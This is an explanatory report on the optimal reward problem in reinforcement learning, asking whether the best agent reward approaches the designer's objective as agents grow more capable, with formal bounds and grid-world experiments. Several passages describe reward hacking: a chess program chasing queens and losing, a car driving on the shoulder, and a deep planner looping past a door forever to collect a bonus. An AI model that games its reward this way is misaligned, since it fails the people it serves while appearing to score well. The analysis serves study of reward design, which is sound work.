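# Whether the best reward for an agent approaches its designer's objective as the agent grows more capable

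## What an agent's reward is, and why it may differ from the designer's objective

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent chooses actions to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal called the reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train robots, game players and, more recently, language models that reason and write code. The designer of each system must decide what earns reward and how much. Rewarding exactly what the designer wants is often a poor choice, because many agents achieve more of it when they are rewarded for something else. Theoretical work from 2009 to 2011 traced this effect to the agents' limitations, which suggests that it should fade as agents improve.

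### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes a state and takes an action. The state describes the current situation, such as the agent's square on a grid and whether it is hungry. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

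What the agent tries to make large is the return, which is some way of adding up rewards over time. A common choice is the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. At γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later than another counts for about 37% as much. One can also take the plain total over a fixed number of steps, or the average per step. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

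An agent can learn a good policy by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry it just used a small fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action b in the new state s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one, because it would otherwise never learn more about actions that looked bad early on.

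Or the agent can plan. For this it needs a model, a set of estimated probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent that plans to depth H scores each action by looking H steps ahead:

Q(s, a, H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′, H − 1) ]

The sum runs over possible next states, the maximum is over next actions a′, and every score at depth zero is zero. A reward more than H steps away adds nothing to any score. Suppose an agent has a perfectly accurate reward for eating, but the nearest food is five steps away and the agent looks only three steps ahead. All its actions then score the same, so it can only pick among them at random.

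### Judging behaviour and guiding it

The designer usually judges the agent's behaviour by the same reward function that the agent's learning or planning algorithm uses to choose actions. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls these two uses evaluation and guidance, and notes that a designer need not use the same function for both. In this report, the designer's objective is the reward function, together with the way its rewards are summed, that the designer uses to judge behaviour. The agent reward is the reward function that the agent trains on or plans with, which the designer is free to choose.

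*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis that gives the fullest account of this separation, illustrates it with chess. The designer wants a program that wins as often as possible. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing match that objective exactly, but they come only at the end of the game. A planner that looks only a few moves ahead won't reach them for most of the game, and a learner has to work out which of several dozen moves led to the result. So the designer might also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen. The designer values the capture only as a subgoal, but its reward arrives early enough for a weak program to use.

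A chess program that is rewarded for winning queens and has become good at it may chase one and lose the game. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the given reward in a way that fails the designer's objective. Textbooks therefore advise designers to use reward to tell the agent what to achieve, never how. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues quote that advice and accept it as a caution for designers who write their hunches into the reward by hand. They answer that rewards containing knowledge of the "how" can bring large gains, and that they found theirs by extensive search, scoring each candidate on the real objective. Their reply is sound but limited, because such a search tests a reward on one agent and doesn't show how a stronger agent would behave if given the same reward later.

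An agent's reward can also differ from the objective by accident. Sorg imagines the designer of a self-driving car who penalises crashes and rewards arrival, then finds the car driving on the shoulder because nothing in the reward counts against it. The designer meant to write down the objective but produced a proxy reward, which only approximates it. Sorg sets this difficulty aside and assumes that designers know their own preferences. The assumption matters because the theory's advice to give a strong agent the objective itself is useful only to a designer who can write the objective down, which is easier for a chess program than for a car.

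### The optimal reward problem

With the two functions apart, choosing the agent reward becomes an optimisation problem. In Sorg's notation, slightly simplified, it reads:

R⋆ = arg max over R ∈ ℛ of E[ U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

An agent G, fully specified except for its reward, acts in an environment M. G(R) is that agent with reward R. Running G(R) in M produces a history h, the full record of observations and actions, which varies between runs by chance. The designer's objective, Rₒ, assigns each history a return U(h). The problem is to find the optimal agent reward R⋆, the reward in a candidate set ℛ whose agent has the highest expected U(h).

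R enters this expression only through G(R), so it affects the outcome only through the agent's behaviour. The amount of R that the agent collects has no bearing on the choice. If an agent collects a lot of reward for capturing queens, that counts here only if it also wins more games.

One guarantee follows at once. If the objective Rₒ is itself among the candidates, the optimal agent reward does at least as well as the objective, since the best member of a set cannot be worse than any other member. Sorg notes that this holds even when agent and designer add up rewards differently, which is common: engineers often train Q-learning agents on discounted returns and then judge them by undiscounted totals. The difference between the two scores is the gain from reward design:

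gain = E[ U(h) ] under G(R⋆) − E[ U(h) ] under G(Rₒ)

If the set includes Rₒ, the gain is never negative, though it may well be zero. This guarantee applies to a particular agent and environment, and it does not cover a reward that a designer has merely guessed. Bratman and colleagues stress that the optimal agent reward depends on the agent, the environment and the objective together. They see this as the formal departure from earlier work, which built rewards from knowledge of the task alone. That earlier work includes potential-based shaping, which adds reward for progress without changing which policy is optimal.

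Finding R⋆ also takes computation, which the formula leaves out. Bratman and colleagues use the term weak mitigation for cases where a reward better than the objective exists, regardless of how it is found. Strong mitigation is a harder standard. It requires that a designer with a fixed amount of computation, who uses part of it to search for a reward and the rest to plan, still does better than one who uses all of it to plan with the objective. They report strong mitigation in several small simulated worlds and in the board game Othello. This standard is more relevant in practice, because an engineer has little use for a good reward that takes thousands of trial runs to find if the same computation could be used to make the agent itself stronger.

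### From evolution to engineering

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, observed that an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, so something must have determined what triggers them. They treated evolution as the designer and reproductive fitness as the objective, and defined the optimal reward as the one that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. One of their experiments puts a Q-learning agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 when it was hungry and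 not thirsty, so it discouraged thirst even though thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of this penalty mattered a good deal. Results were best when the two hunger values differed by 0.04, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent kept its thirst down and ate too little.

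At the University of Michigan, Sorg and thesis supervisors Singh and Lewis turned to artificial agents, with an engineer instead of evolution as the designer. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an artificial agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, a question they thought researchers seldom raised. They concluded that bounded agents, which are kept from maximising their reward by limits in their planning, memory, data, model or learning rule, should often have different goals from their designers, and that the right difference depends on the limit. The group then worked on how to search for a good reward. The 2009 experiments had tried every candidate on a list, which is impractical for large sets. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a method that instead adjusts the reward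 step by step during the agent's lifetime. Sorg's 2011 thesis brought this work together and compared bounded with unbounded agents, which is the basis for expecting the best reward to approach the designer's objective as agents grow more capable.

### What "more capable" can mean

Sorg borrows an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people fear snakes, and still fear a particular snake after being told it is harmless. The economists attribute this to people being poor at telling snakes apart when a mistake may be fatal, so that a general fear serves them better than their own judgement would. If so, a creature that could reliably identify every snake would not need the fear. But it might still need some other built-in preference if it planned badly or was new to the area.

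A designer can make an artificial agent more capable by letting it plan deeper, giving it more data, giving it a larger or more accurate model, improving its perception, or training it for longer. These changes remedy different weaknesses. A reward for capturing the queen helps a chess program that cannot search as far as checkmate, and deeper search addresses that limit directly. An agent with little experience may benefit from an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for visiting what is new or uncertain to it, and more data should make the bonus less necessary. For an agent whose model cannot properly represent part of its environment, Sorg proposes a penalty for entering the places it models badly, and compares the effect to anxiety. Deeper planning would not fix this weakness, because the agent would only make longer plans from wrong predictions. More data may not help either if the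 form of the model is at fault.

So the gain from reward design could disappear as one ability grows and persist as another does. The effect of longer training is especially hard to interpret, because it gives a learner time both to get over a slow start, which makes helpful extra rewards less necessary, and to discover ways of collecting those rewards that its designer never thought of. Capability also depends on the task. An agent that looks eight steps ahead has all the depth it needs in a maze where food is never more than eight steps away, but very little for chess. Developers of large language models tend to increase model size, data and training together, so when a newer model responds differently to the same reward, it is hard to tell which change is responsible.

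Bratman and colleagues list as a known result that an agent with no limits relative to its environment gains nothing from any reward other than the objective. The convergence claim is stronger, holding that the gain from reward design shrinks to zero as an agent approaches that unlimited one. Testing this means holding the designer's objective fixed, improving the agent in some stated respect, finding the best reward for the improved agent, and checking whether its advantage over the objective has narrowed. However, engineers usually reuse an old reward instead of searching again for each new agent. A reward that was optimal for the old agent is not guaranteed to help the new one and can do worse than the objective. The cases must therefore also show whether a bonus that helped a weak agent still helps a strong one, or whether the strong agent collects it at the objective's expense.

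## The argument that an unlimited agent needs only the designer's objective

The convergence claim comes from a short argument about agents without limits. Sorg and colleagues conjectured its main step in 2010, and Sorg asserted it in the thesis a year later. The step is correct and easy to prove, but in its original form it holds for any reward, so it gives no reason to prefer the designer's objective. A slightly different argument, about agents that get better at maximising whatever reward they have, does give a reason.

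### Four agents

Sorg compares the agents a designer would pick in four cases. In each case, the designer picks the available agent that scores highest on the designer's objective. A designer with ordinary resources picks from a set Θ of agents that a given computer can run, such as planners up to some depth. A designer without such limits picks from a larger set Θ̄, which contains every possible rule for choosing actions from the history so far. With either set, the designer must use the objective as the agent's reward or is free to use the best reward from a set ℛ.

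| | Bounded: designer picks from Θ | Unbounded: designer picks from Θ̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reward is the designer's objective | A | B |
| Agent reward is the best one in ℛ | C | D |

Let each letter also stand for that agent's expected return on the designer's objective. Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more to choose from and takes nothing away (provided ℛ contains the objective), so the score cannot fall:

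A ≤ B ≤ D and A ≤ C ≤ D

This ordering doesn't say whether B or C is better, since B has the better machinery and C the better reward.

Sorg then argues that B and D tie. Θ̄ contains every rule for acting, so B acts by the one with the highest expected return possible in that environment. D also acts by a rule in Θ̄, so it cannot do better. Since C is no better than D, it is also no better than B. Sorg's central claim is that A < C ≤ B in many environments and for many limited sets of agents. In those cases, a good reward can recover some or all of the return the designer loses because of the agent's limits, but never more.

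The 2010 paper has a larger table of six agents, because it also includes designers who settle on one favoured agent without searching Θ. Sorg and colleagues conjecture there that agents E and F perform equally well, because an unbounded agent can already maximise the designer's objective. But E is the best bounded agent with a designed reward and F is the best unbounded one, so a tie between them would mean that an agent's limits do not reduce its performance once the reward is right. The reason given fits C and F, the unbounded agents with and without the objective as their reward, so E is presumably a slip for C.

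### From the tie to a trend

Both works conclude from the tie that reward design has less opportunity to help as the set of available agents expands towards Θ̄.

Suppose computers improve in stages, each stage keeps all the agents of the previous one, and every agent in Θ̄ eventually becomes available. Then B becomes available at some stage. From then on, the best agent with the objective as its reward is as good as B. Since C cannot exceed B, the gain from reward design is zero.

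The conclusion needs both conditions. If engineers only increase planning depth, an agent with a correct model may never become available, and the gain may settle at some positive value. The argument also covers only the limit, not the stages before it. Suppose that over three stages A scores 0, 0 and 10, while C scores 0, 6 and 10. Neither score falls, but the gain goes from 0 to 6 and back to 0. Sorg and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they varied planning depth. The gain started at zero because a planner of depth zero acts at random whatever its reward. So reward design may matter more after an engineer makes a weak agent somewhat stronger, and this would not count against the convergence claim.

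A more serious problem is that the tie has little to do with the designer's objective. Θ̄ contains every rule for acting, including rules that ignore reward, such as a chess program that stores the best move for every position. Because the designer can pick that program, B's score would stay the same if the objective in the top row of the table were replaced by a reward of zero for everything, or by a penalty for winning. The tie shows only that the reward doesn't matter when the designer can choose the behaviour directly.

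Sorg says that the thesis concentrates on agents that try to maximise their reward, but introduces this as a restriction on the bounded set Θ. Θ̄ has no such restriction, so expanding Θ to Θ̄ both removes limits on computation and adds agents whose behaviour doesn't depend on reward.

Engineers train agents with a learning or planning method that responds to reward, and over the years they make the method better at maximising whatever reward they give it. A constant reward is useless however good the method becomes, and a penalty for winning does more harm as the method improves. Any argument for giving a strong agent the designer's objective as its reward has to be about agents that maximise the reward they are given.

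### A bound on the gain

The argument takes one line. Write J(R) for the expected return, on the designer's objective, of an agent with reward R, and J\* for the highest expected return that any behaviour can reach. Suppose that the agent with the objective Rₒ as its reward falls at most e short of J\*. Then for every other reward R,

J(R) − J(Rₒ) ≤ J\* − (J\* − e) = e

because J(R) cannot exceed J\*. So the gain from reward design is at most e, whatever the environment and whatever rewards the designer considers. As an agent gets better at maximising the objective, e shrinks and the possible gain shrinks with it.

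The same argument works for a reward other than Rₒ. If an agent with that reward scores at most e below the best possible score on the objective, no alternative reward can add more than e. But if the agent's reward is the objective, e must fall as the agent becomes a better maximiser, because maximising the reward better then means scoring higher on the objective. With any other reward, an agent can become a better maximiser while its score on the objective stays the same or drops.

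The shortfall e covers everything that separates the agent from the best possible behaviour, including the time it spends learning. Suppose an agent earns nothing in its first 2,000 steps and then earns the maximum of one point per step. Over a life of 10,000 steps, e is 2,000 points, and a reward that speeds up learning could recover up to that much. If the designer instead judges by the average per step over an endless run, the same agent has an e of zero and no reward can improve it. Singh and colleagues made a similar point in 2010, writing that a simple reward for fitness would be enough for agents that had enough time in an unchanging environment and a learning method sure to converge on the optimal policy. They added that fitness over the whole lifetime is what matters, and that it usually depends more on how efficiently an agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach.

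Ignorance also counts towards e, so computing power alone does not make an agent unlimited. For a single fixed maze, Θ̄ includes the rule that walks straight to the food from the first step, so the best agent never has to learn where the food is. If the designer wants one agent for many mazes, Sorg treats them as a single environment that begins with a random draw of the maze. The best agent then has to find out which maze it is in. It is a Bayes-optimal learner, which starts from the correct probability of each maze and accounts for the value of further information when it plans. A planner of infinite depth that is wrong about which mazes are common still performs worse than this learner, and a designer who knows better can recover some of the lost performance through the reward.

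Finally, e can be large for a perfect maximiser that adds up rewards differently from its designer. Suppose an agent can take one point and stop, or wait 30 steps for three points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the three points are worth 3 × 0.95³⁰, or about 0.64, so the agent takes the single point. A designer who doesn't discount loses two points. Raising the delayed reward from three to five makes it worth about 1.07 to the agent, which then waits. Changing the reward therefore gains the designer two points, and better planning by the agent wouldn't reduce that gain. The convergence claim has to assume that the agent sums rewards the way its designer does. Sorg's foraging agents don't meet this condition, since they plan with a discount factor of 0.99 while the designer judges them by their average reward per step. Sorg notes that choosing the discount factor is itself a way of designing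 the agent's goals.

### The gain converges, and the reward need not

A shrinking e limits how much better than the objective another reward can be, but many other rewards may still be just as good. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. More generally, a perfect maximiser behaves equally well under any reward whose optimal policies are all optimal for the objective too. A designer who searched for the best reward for such an agent might well find one that looks nothing like the objective. The argument therefore shows that the objective ends up among the best rewards, but not that the best reward has to approach the objective as the agent improves.

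This also explains why Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, seem to disagree with Sorg. They hold that an agent that fully understands how the world works does "strictly better" if it cares only about the number of its descendants than if it also puts weight on eating and sex. For Sorg's unbounded agents, the objective only ties with the best reward the designer can choose from ℛ, which may be the objective itself or something equivalent to it. Samuelson and Swinkels instead compare the objective with a reward that gives food and sex a value of their own. An agent with that reward does worse if the extra value ever leads it to choose a meal over a descendant, and equally well if the extra value never changes a choice.

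### A bonus that stops working

For a strong agent, a reward other than the objective can at best do no harm. A very small environment shows how much harm it can do. An agent begins at a start position, where it can wait or go to a door. At the door it can enter the goal, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go back to the start. Nothing else earns reward. The designer discounts reward by a factor of 0.95 per step. The best behaviour is to go to the door and enter, which is worth 0.95 to the designer because the reward comes on the second step.

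Consider a planner that knows the environment perfectly but looks only one step ahead. At the door it sees the reward of 1 and enters. At the start both actions score zero, so it chooses at random. If V is its expected return from the start, then half the time it waits and is back where it began one step later, and half the time it reaches the door and then enters:

V = ½ · 0.95 · V + ½ · 0.95

This gives V = 0.475 / 0.525, or about 0.905. The designer then adds a bonus of 0.2 for each arrival at the door. Going to the door scores 0.2 and waiting scores nothing, so the planner goes straight there, enters, and earns the designer the full 0.95. The gain of about 0.045 is the most any reward could achieve, because it equals the planner's shortfall without the bonus.

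A planner that looks two steps ahead doesn't need the bonus, because the goal is within its range from the start. The bonus doesn't mislead it either, because at the door, entering scores 1, while going back and returning scores only 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

With three steps of lookahead, a planner at the door can consider going back, returning, and then entering. This scores

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 1 = 0.19 + 0.9025 = 1.0925

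which is more than the 1 for entering at once. So it goes back. It has planned to enter on its next visit, but when it is at the door again it repeats the calculation, gets the same result and goes back again. It never enters, and the designer gets nothing. Deeper planners do the same. For a planner with no limit on depth, walking back and forth for ever is worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.9025), or about 1.95, which really is the best way to maximise the reward it has.

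| Planning depth | Designer's return without the bonus | Designer's return with a bonus of 0.2 | Bonuses that do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.95 | any size |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | below about 1.053 |
| 3 or more | 0.95 | 0 | below about 0.103 |

The last column depends on when a trip back to the start stops being worthwhile. From depth 3 on, this happens when 0.95 × bonus + 0.9025 is less than 1. A bonus of 0.05 meets this condition and harms no planner of any depth. But bonuses of 0.05, 0.2 and 50 all help the one-step planner equally, so a designer searching for the best reward for that planner has no reason to pick 0.05.

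The convergence claim holds in this example if the designer chooses the reward afresh for each planner, since the gain from reward design is then 0.045 at depth 1 and zero at every greater depth. A designer who keeps the 0.2 bonus sees no change at depth 2 but loses everything at depth 3, so the result at depth 2 would have been poor evidence that the bonus was safe. The bonus fails because the agent receives it every time it reaches the door and loses nothing when it leaves. A designer can correct this without removing the bonus.

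### How much a wrong reward can cost

The harm has a general limit when the agent reward stays close to the objective. Suppose the two differ by at most b at every step, and agent and designer use the same discount factor γ. Then for any fixed way of behaving, the return under one differs from the return under the other by at most

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

An agent that is optimal for its own reward loses at most 2b / (1 − γ) on the designer's objective, compared with the behaviour that is best for the designer. This bound is the sum of two possible errors: the agent's reward may overstate the value of the agent's behaviour by up to b / (1 − γ), and it may understate the value of the designer's preferred behaviour by up to the same amount.

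No general bound can be tighter, as a machine with two levers shows. One lever is worth 2b to the designer at every pull, and the other is worth nothing. If the agent's reward is b for either lever, it is off by b in both cases, and a perfect maximiser may always pull the worthless lever. The designer then loses 2b at every step.

Such a guarantee is only useful when b is very small. The bound is 40 times b at a discount factor of 0.95, 200 times at 0.99, and 2,000 times at 0.999, so the reward has to be more exact the further ahead the designer wants the agent to look. In the door example, b is 0.2 and the bound is 8, although the designer can lose at most 0.95. Even the harmless bonus of 0.05 gives a bound of 2.

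When a reward adds a bonus to the objective, the designer's loss is at most the extra bonus that the agent collects compared with the designer's preferred behaviour. Otherwise the preferred behaviour would have earned more in total, and an optimal agent would have chosen it. An agent that walks back and forth for ever collects about 2.05 in bonuses, and one that goes straight to the goal collects 0.2, so the loss can be at most 1.85. The size of the bonus matters less here than the agent's ability to collect it repeatedly.

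An agent that falls short of optimal for its reward by at most d loses at most 2b / (1 − γ) + d. Making the agent more capable reduces d but doesn't change the first term. So if the reward is slightly wrong, greater capability can't bring this bound below 2b / (1 − γ). The actual loss can rise as capability increases, as it does between depths 2 and 3 in the door example.

### Whether an objective can be written as a reward

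The argument assumes that some reward function Rₒ expresses the designer's objective exactly. For designers who know their own preferences, Sorg cites a result from decision theory that, under mild conditions, one can represent preferences between histories by giving each history a number. Sorg then splits that number into rewards at each step and a way of adding them up. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the general idea as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

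Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient methods that, for a known finite environment, either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

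One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, like an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The designer wants it to press a different colour in each room and doesn't care which colour it presses in which room. A reward that expresses this has to make "red then blue" and "blue then red" both optimal. But then either colour is optimal in each room, and with a Markov reward any combination of optimal choices is optimal, including red in both rooms.

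This weakens the case for the objective less than it may seem to. The designer can reward red in the first room and blue in the second, and a capable agent will then behave acceptably, although this reward doesn't express the designer's indifference between the two acceptable arrangements. Alternatively, the designer can reward the agent whenever it presses a different colour from last time. Sorg's definition already allows this, because it lets a reward function use the whole history.

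Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They start from preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. The first four of their five conditions are the standard ones from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
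- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

With these four alone, a suitable reward always exists. The reward at each step is the change in the value of the history so far. But computing it may require a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

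The fifth condition is new, and it makes a Markov reward possible. It requires that adding the same first step to the start of two possible futures multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor depends only on that first step and acts as the discount. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, expresses the designer's preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. The two-room task violates the fifth condition because the value of pressing blue depends on which button the agent pressed before.

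Some ordinary goals fail the conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another within bounds can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible per trip while arriving late on at most 10% of trips. Plan A earns 10 per trip and is late 10% of the time, and plan B earns 20 and is late 15% of the time. The company prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the company uses plan C, which earns 5 and is never late, for half of its trips. Using A for the other half would earn an average of 7.5 with 5% of trips late, and using B would earn 12.5 with 7.5% late. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B. No reward reproduces this reversal, even one that depends on the whole history of a trip, because expected reward always respects independence. The company can often add a penalty for lateness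 to the reward and adjust it until the taxis stay within the limit. But the right penalty depends on the traffic and the city, so somebody has to find it again when these change, however capable the driving program is.

Aversion to risk raises a similar difficulty. In an example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. A designer who cares enough about a predictable total wants the agent to choose the number it didn't get the first time, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward can make the agent do this if the state leaves out the first number, but adding that number to the state solves the problem.

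In these cases, even an unlimited agent needs a carefully designed reward. The convergence claim applies to goals that meet the conditions, such as winning at chess or collecting food.

Even if an objective can be written as a reward, the designer can use it only if it is in ℛ, the set of rewards they can choose from. Bowling and colleagues allow for designers who observe more than the agent does and compute the reward from what they observe, but often nobody can make the relevant observation in time. The designer of a tutoring program may care about what pupils remember a year later, while training can only use the test they take the same day. If the agent maximises its reward, no amount of capability makes up for the missing objective. The designer can at best find a reward close to the objective and rely on the bound of 2b / (1 − γ), which requires knowing how large b is.

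## How the best reward changes as a learner gets more time and data

A learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment loses reward while it learns how to behave, so giving it a longer life is one way to make it more capable. In the Fish-or-Bait experiment, Sorg varied an agent's lifespan and searched for the best reward again at each one, which is necessary to test the convergence claim.

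### Fish-or-Bait

The environment is a grid of 36 squares with barriers between some of them. One corner holds an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. At each step the agent moves, picks up a worm or eats. It can carry one worm at a time and must bring one as bait to eat a fish. Eating on the way uses up the worm. The designer's objective gives 0.04 for each worm eaten and 1.0 for each fish, summed over the agent's life without discounting. An agent that stays in the worm corner can get 0.04 per step by eating at every step, so fishing yields more only if a round trip takes fewer than 25 steps.

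The agent uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Its table entries start at zero, and it takes a random action 10% of the time. Sorg tested lives of 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000. A candidate reward assigns one number to having just eaten a fish, one to having just eaten a worm, and one to having eaten neither. Each number could take 39 values between −1 and 1, which makes about 59,000 candidates. For each length of life, Sorg averaged the winning candidate's score over 200 runs.

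Sorg compared the winning reward with the best version of the objective, where each version added the same constant to all three numbers. Over a life of fixed length, adding a constant doesn't change which behavior is better, but it does change how a Q-learner explores. If most rewards are slightly negative, the table entries for actions the agent has tried sink below zero while those for untried actions stay at zero, so the agent picks what it hasn't tried yet. Singh and colleagues also saw this effect in an experiment where the best reward based purely on fitness included a small penalty for every hungry step. Sorg's comparison is demanding because the objective also benefits from better exploration.

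The optimal agent reward still did better at every length of life. It changed sharply as lives grew longer:

| Length of life (steps) | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | slightly positive | zero | worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | strongly positive | strongly negative | worms |
| 26,000 to 50,000 | strongly negative | strongly positive | fish |
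| *Designer's objective* | *0.04* | *1.0* | |

Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, so rewarding fish doesn't help agents with shorter lives. An agent with 20,000 steps has time to learn, but not enough time afterwards to make up for the worms it missed while learning. The best reward for this agent therefore keeps it away from fish, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm.

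From 26,000 steps on, the penalty for worms stops the agent from settling in the worm corner. With the plain objective as its reward, a learner finds worms first, and its table entries for eating them climb towards 0.04 / (1 − 0.99) = 4. The entries for carrying a worm towards the fish are still near zero, so the agent discovers fishing only if several random actions in a row take it to the fish. The penalty keeps the agent from learning to value eating worms, and widens the difference in value between eating the worm and carrying it on. As a general principle, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) recommend choosing, among rewards with the same optimal behaviour, those that make the best action easy to distinguish from the others, because agents learn faster from them.

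The best version of the objective produced an agent that fished only once lives reached about 40,000 steps, when its constant became low enough to make worms slightly unrewarding. The optimal agent reward had a small lead up to 25,000 steps. Its lead rose steeply from 26,000 steps and stayed near 450 points after 40,000.

By a rough calculation, the 450 points seem to come from the agent learning to fish about 6,000 steps sooner under the better reward. If a fishing agent earns nothing for 12,000 steps and matches a worm-eater's total at step 26,000, it earns about 1,040 points in 14,000 steps. That is 0.074 per step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. At that rate, earning 450 points takes about 6,000 steps.

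Sorg also varied how often the agent acts at random. The more often it does, the longer it must live before the optimal reward switches to fish. One random action in six is eating, so an agent that acts at random 10% of the time has a 1 in 60 chance at each step of eating its bait worm by accident, and the worm survives a seven-step walk about 89% of the time. At 50% random actions, the worm survives only about 54% of the time, and the agent wanders more. Two learners with equally long lives can need opposite rewards because one explores more.

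### Gain over a lifetime and gain per step

Whether these results fit the convergence claim depends on how the designer measures the gain from reward design. The total gain over a life was about 450 points at both 40,000 and 50,000 steps, but the gain per step fell from 0.011 to 0.009. If the total gain stayed at 450 points for a million steps, the gain per step would be 0.00045, less than 1% of what fishing earns.

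The lead probably levels off because both agents end up fishing equally well, but one of them started earlier. The late starter never makes up those points, so the gain over a lifetime can persist however long the agent lives, as the bound on the gain allows. The gain per step still goes to zero in the long run.

Designers have reason to care about both how an agent performs while it learns and how well it performs afterward. A household robot that learns on the job wastes its owner's time with every mistake. Someone who trains a chess program in simulation cares only how well the finished program plays. For that designer, a reward that speeds up learning saves computation, but it no longer improves the finished program once training is long enough.

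Given unlimited time, a Q-learner should discover fishing without help. Singh and colleagues note that Q-learning converges on the optimal policy, although strictly this requires its updates to shrink over time. The agent's discount factor of 0.99 doesn't prevent this either, because at that value eating worms for ever is worth 4 to the agent, while a fish every 14 steps is worth between 6 and 7.

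Random actions are a more lasting problem. Q-learning's estimates assume the agent will take the best action at every later step, so they ignore its future random actions. If the agent keeps acting at random 10% of the time, a reward that steers it away from places where a random action is harmful can help it indefinitely. To be sure that the long-run gain from such a reward disappears, the designer also has to reduce the rate of random actions to zero over time.

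The best reward did not approach the designer's objective over the range that Sorg tested. The designer values worms, but the best reward for the longest lives penalized them heavily. The best reward for the shortest lives was closer to the objective in this respect, because it rewarded worms mildly. The gain from using the best reward instead of the objective can still vanish, because an agent that should spend its life fishing loses nothing from a penalty for worms.

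The reward that suits lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps is riskier to keep. An agent with that reward keeps eating worms however long it lives, so over 50,000 steps it earns at most 2,000 points, compared with roughly 2,800 for an agent that learns to fish. In lives of about 25,000 steps, the two agents score about the same, so testing at that length would not reveal the difference.

More time also helps only if the agent has something to learn from. Singh and colleagues tested this with a Q-learner that gets its food from two boxes. It has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. The agent lives for 10,000 steps in one version and 20,000 in another, where the boxes hold no food for the first half. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards in each version. The best one for the longer life gave −0.05 at most hungry steps but only −0.01 just after the agent opened a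 box. The agent therefore practised opening boxes during the empty half and was ready when the food appeared. A reward only for eating, the designer's objective, is the same at every step of that half. It can't teach the agent that boxes matter, so the extra 10,000 steps did not make it a sufficient reward.

### Scarce data and the discount factor

In these experiments the agent gathers its own experience, and the designer counts what it loses while learning. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, removed those losses. Their agent receives a fixed set of data in advance, estimates a model from it, and plans as if the model were exact. The designer judges only the resulting behaviour. Jiang and colleagues kept the reward function the same and varied the agent's discount factor, which Sorg had mostly held fixed. The designer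 judges by a discount factor γ₀, and the agent plans with a factor γ no higher than γ₀.

If the agent's model is exact, lowering the discount factor may save computation but cannot improve the agent's behaviour, and can make it worse. If the model is estimated from few samples, a lower discount factor can improve behaviour. Suppose that action A gives an immediate reward 0.3 higher than action B, and that both actually lead to the same places. From a handful of samples, the agent estimates that B reaches a good state 10 percentage points more often. With a discount factor close to 1, it may value that state 20 points above the alternative. B's future reward then seems about 2 points higher, and the agent wrongly chooses B. With a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no state can be worth more than 2 points above another. B's apparent advantage, discounted by one step,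 is then at most 0.1, and the agent correctly chooses A.

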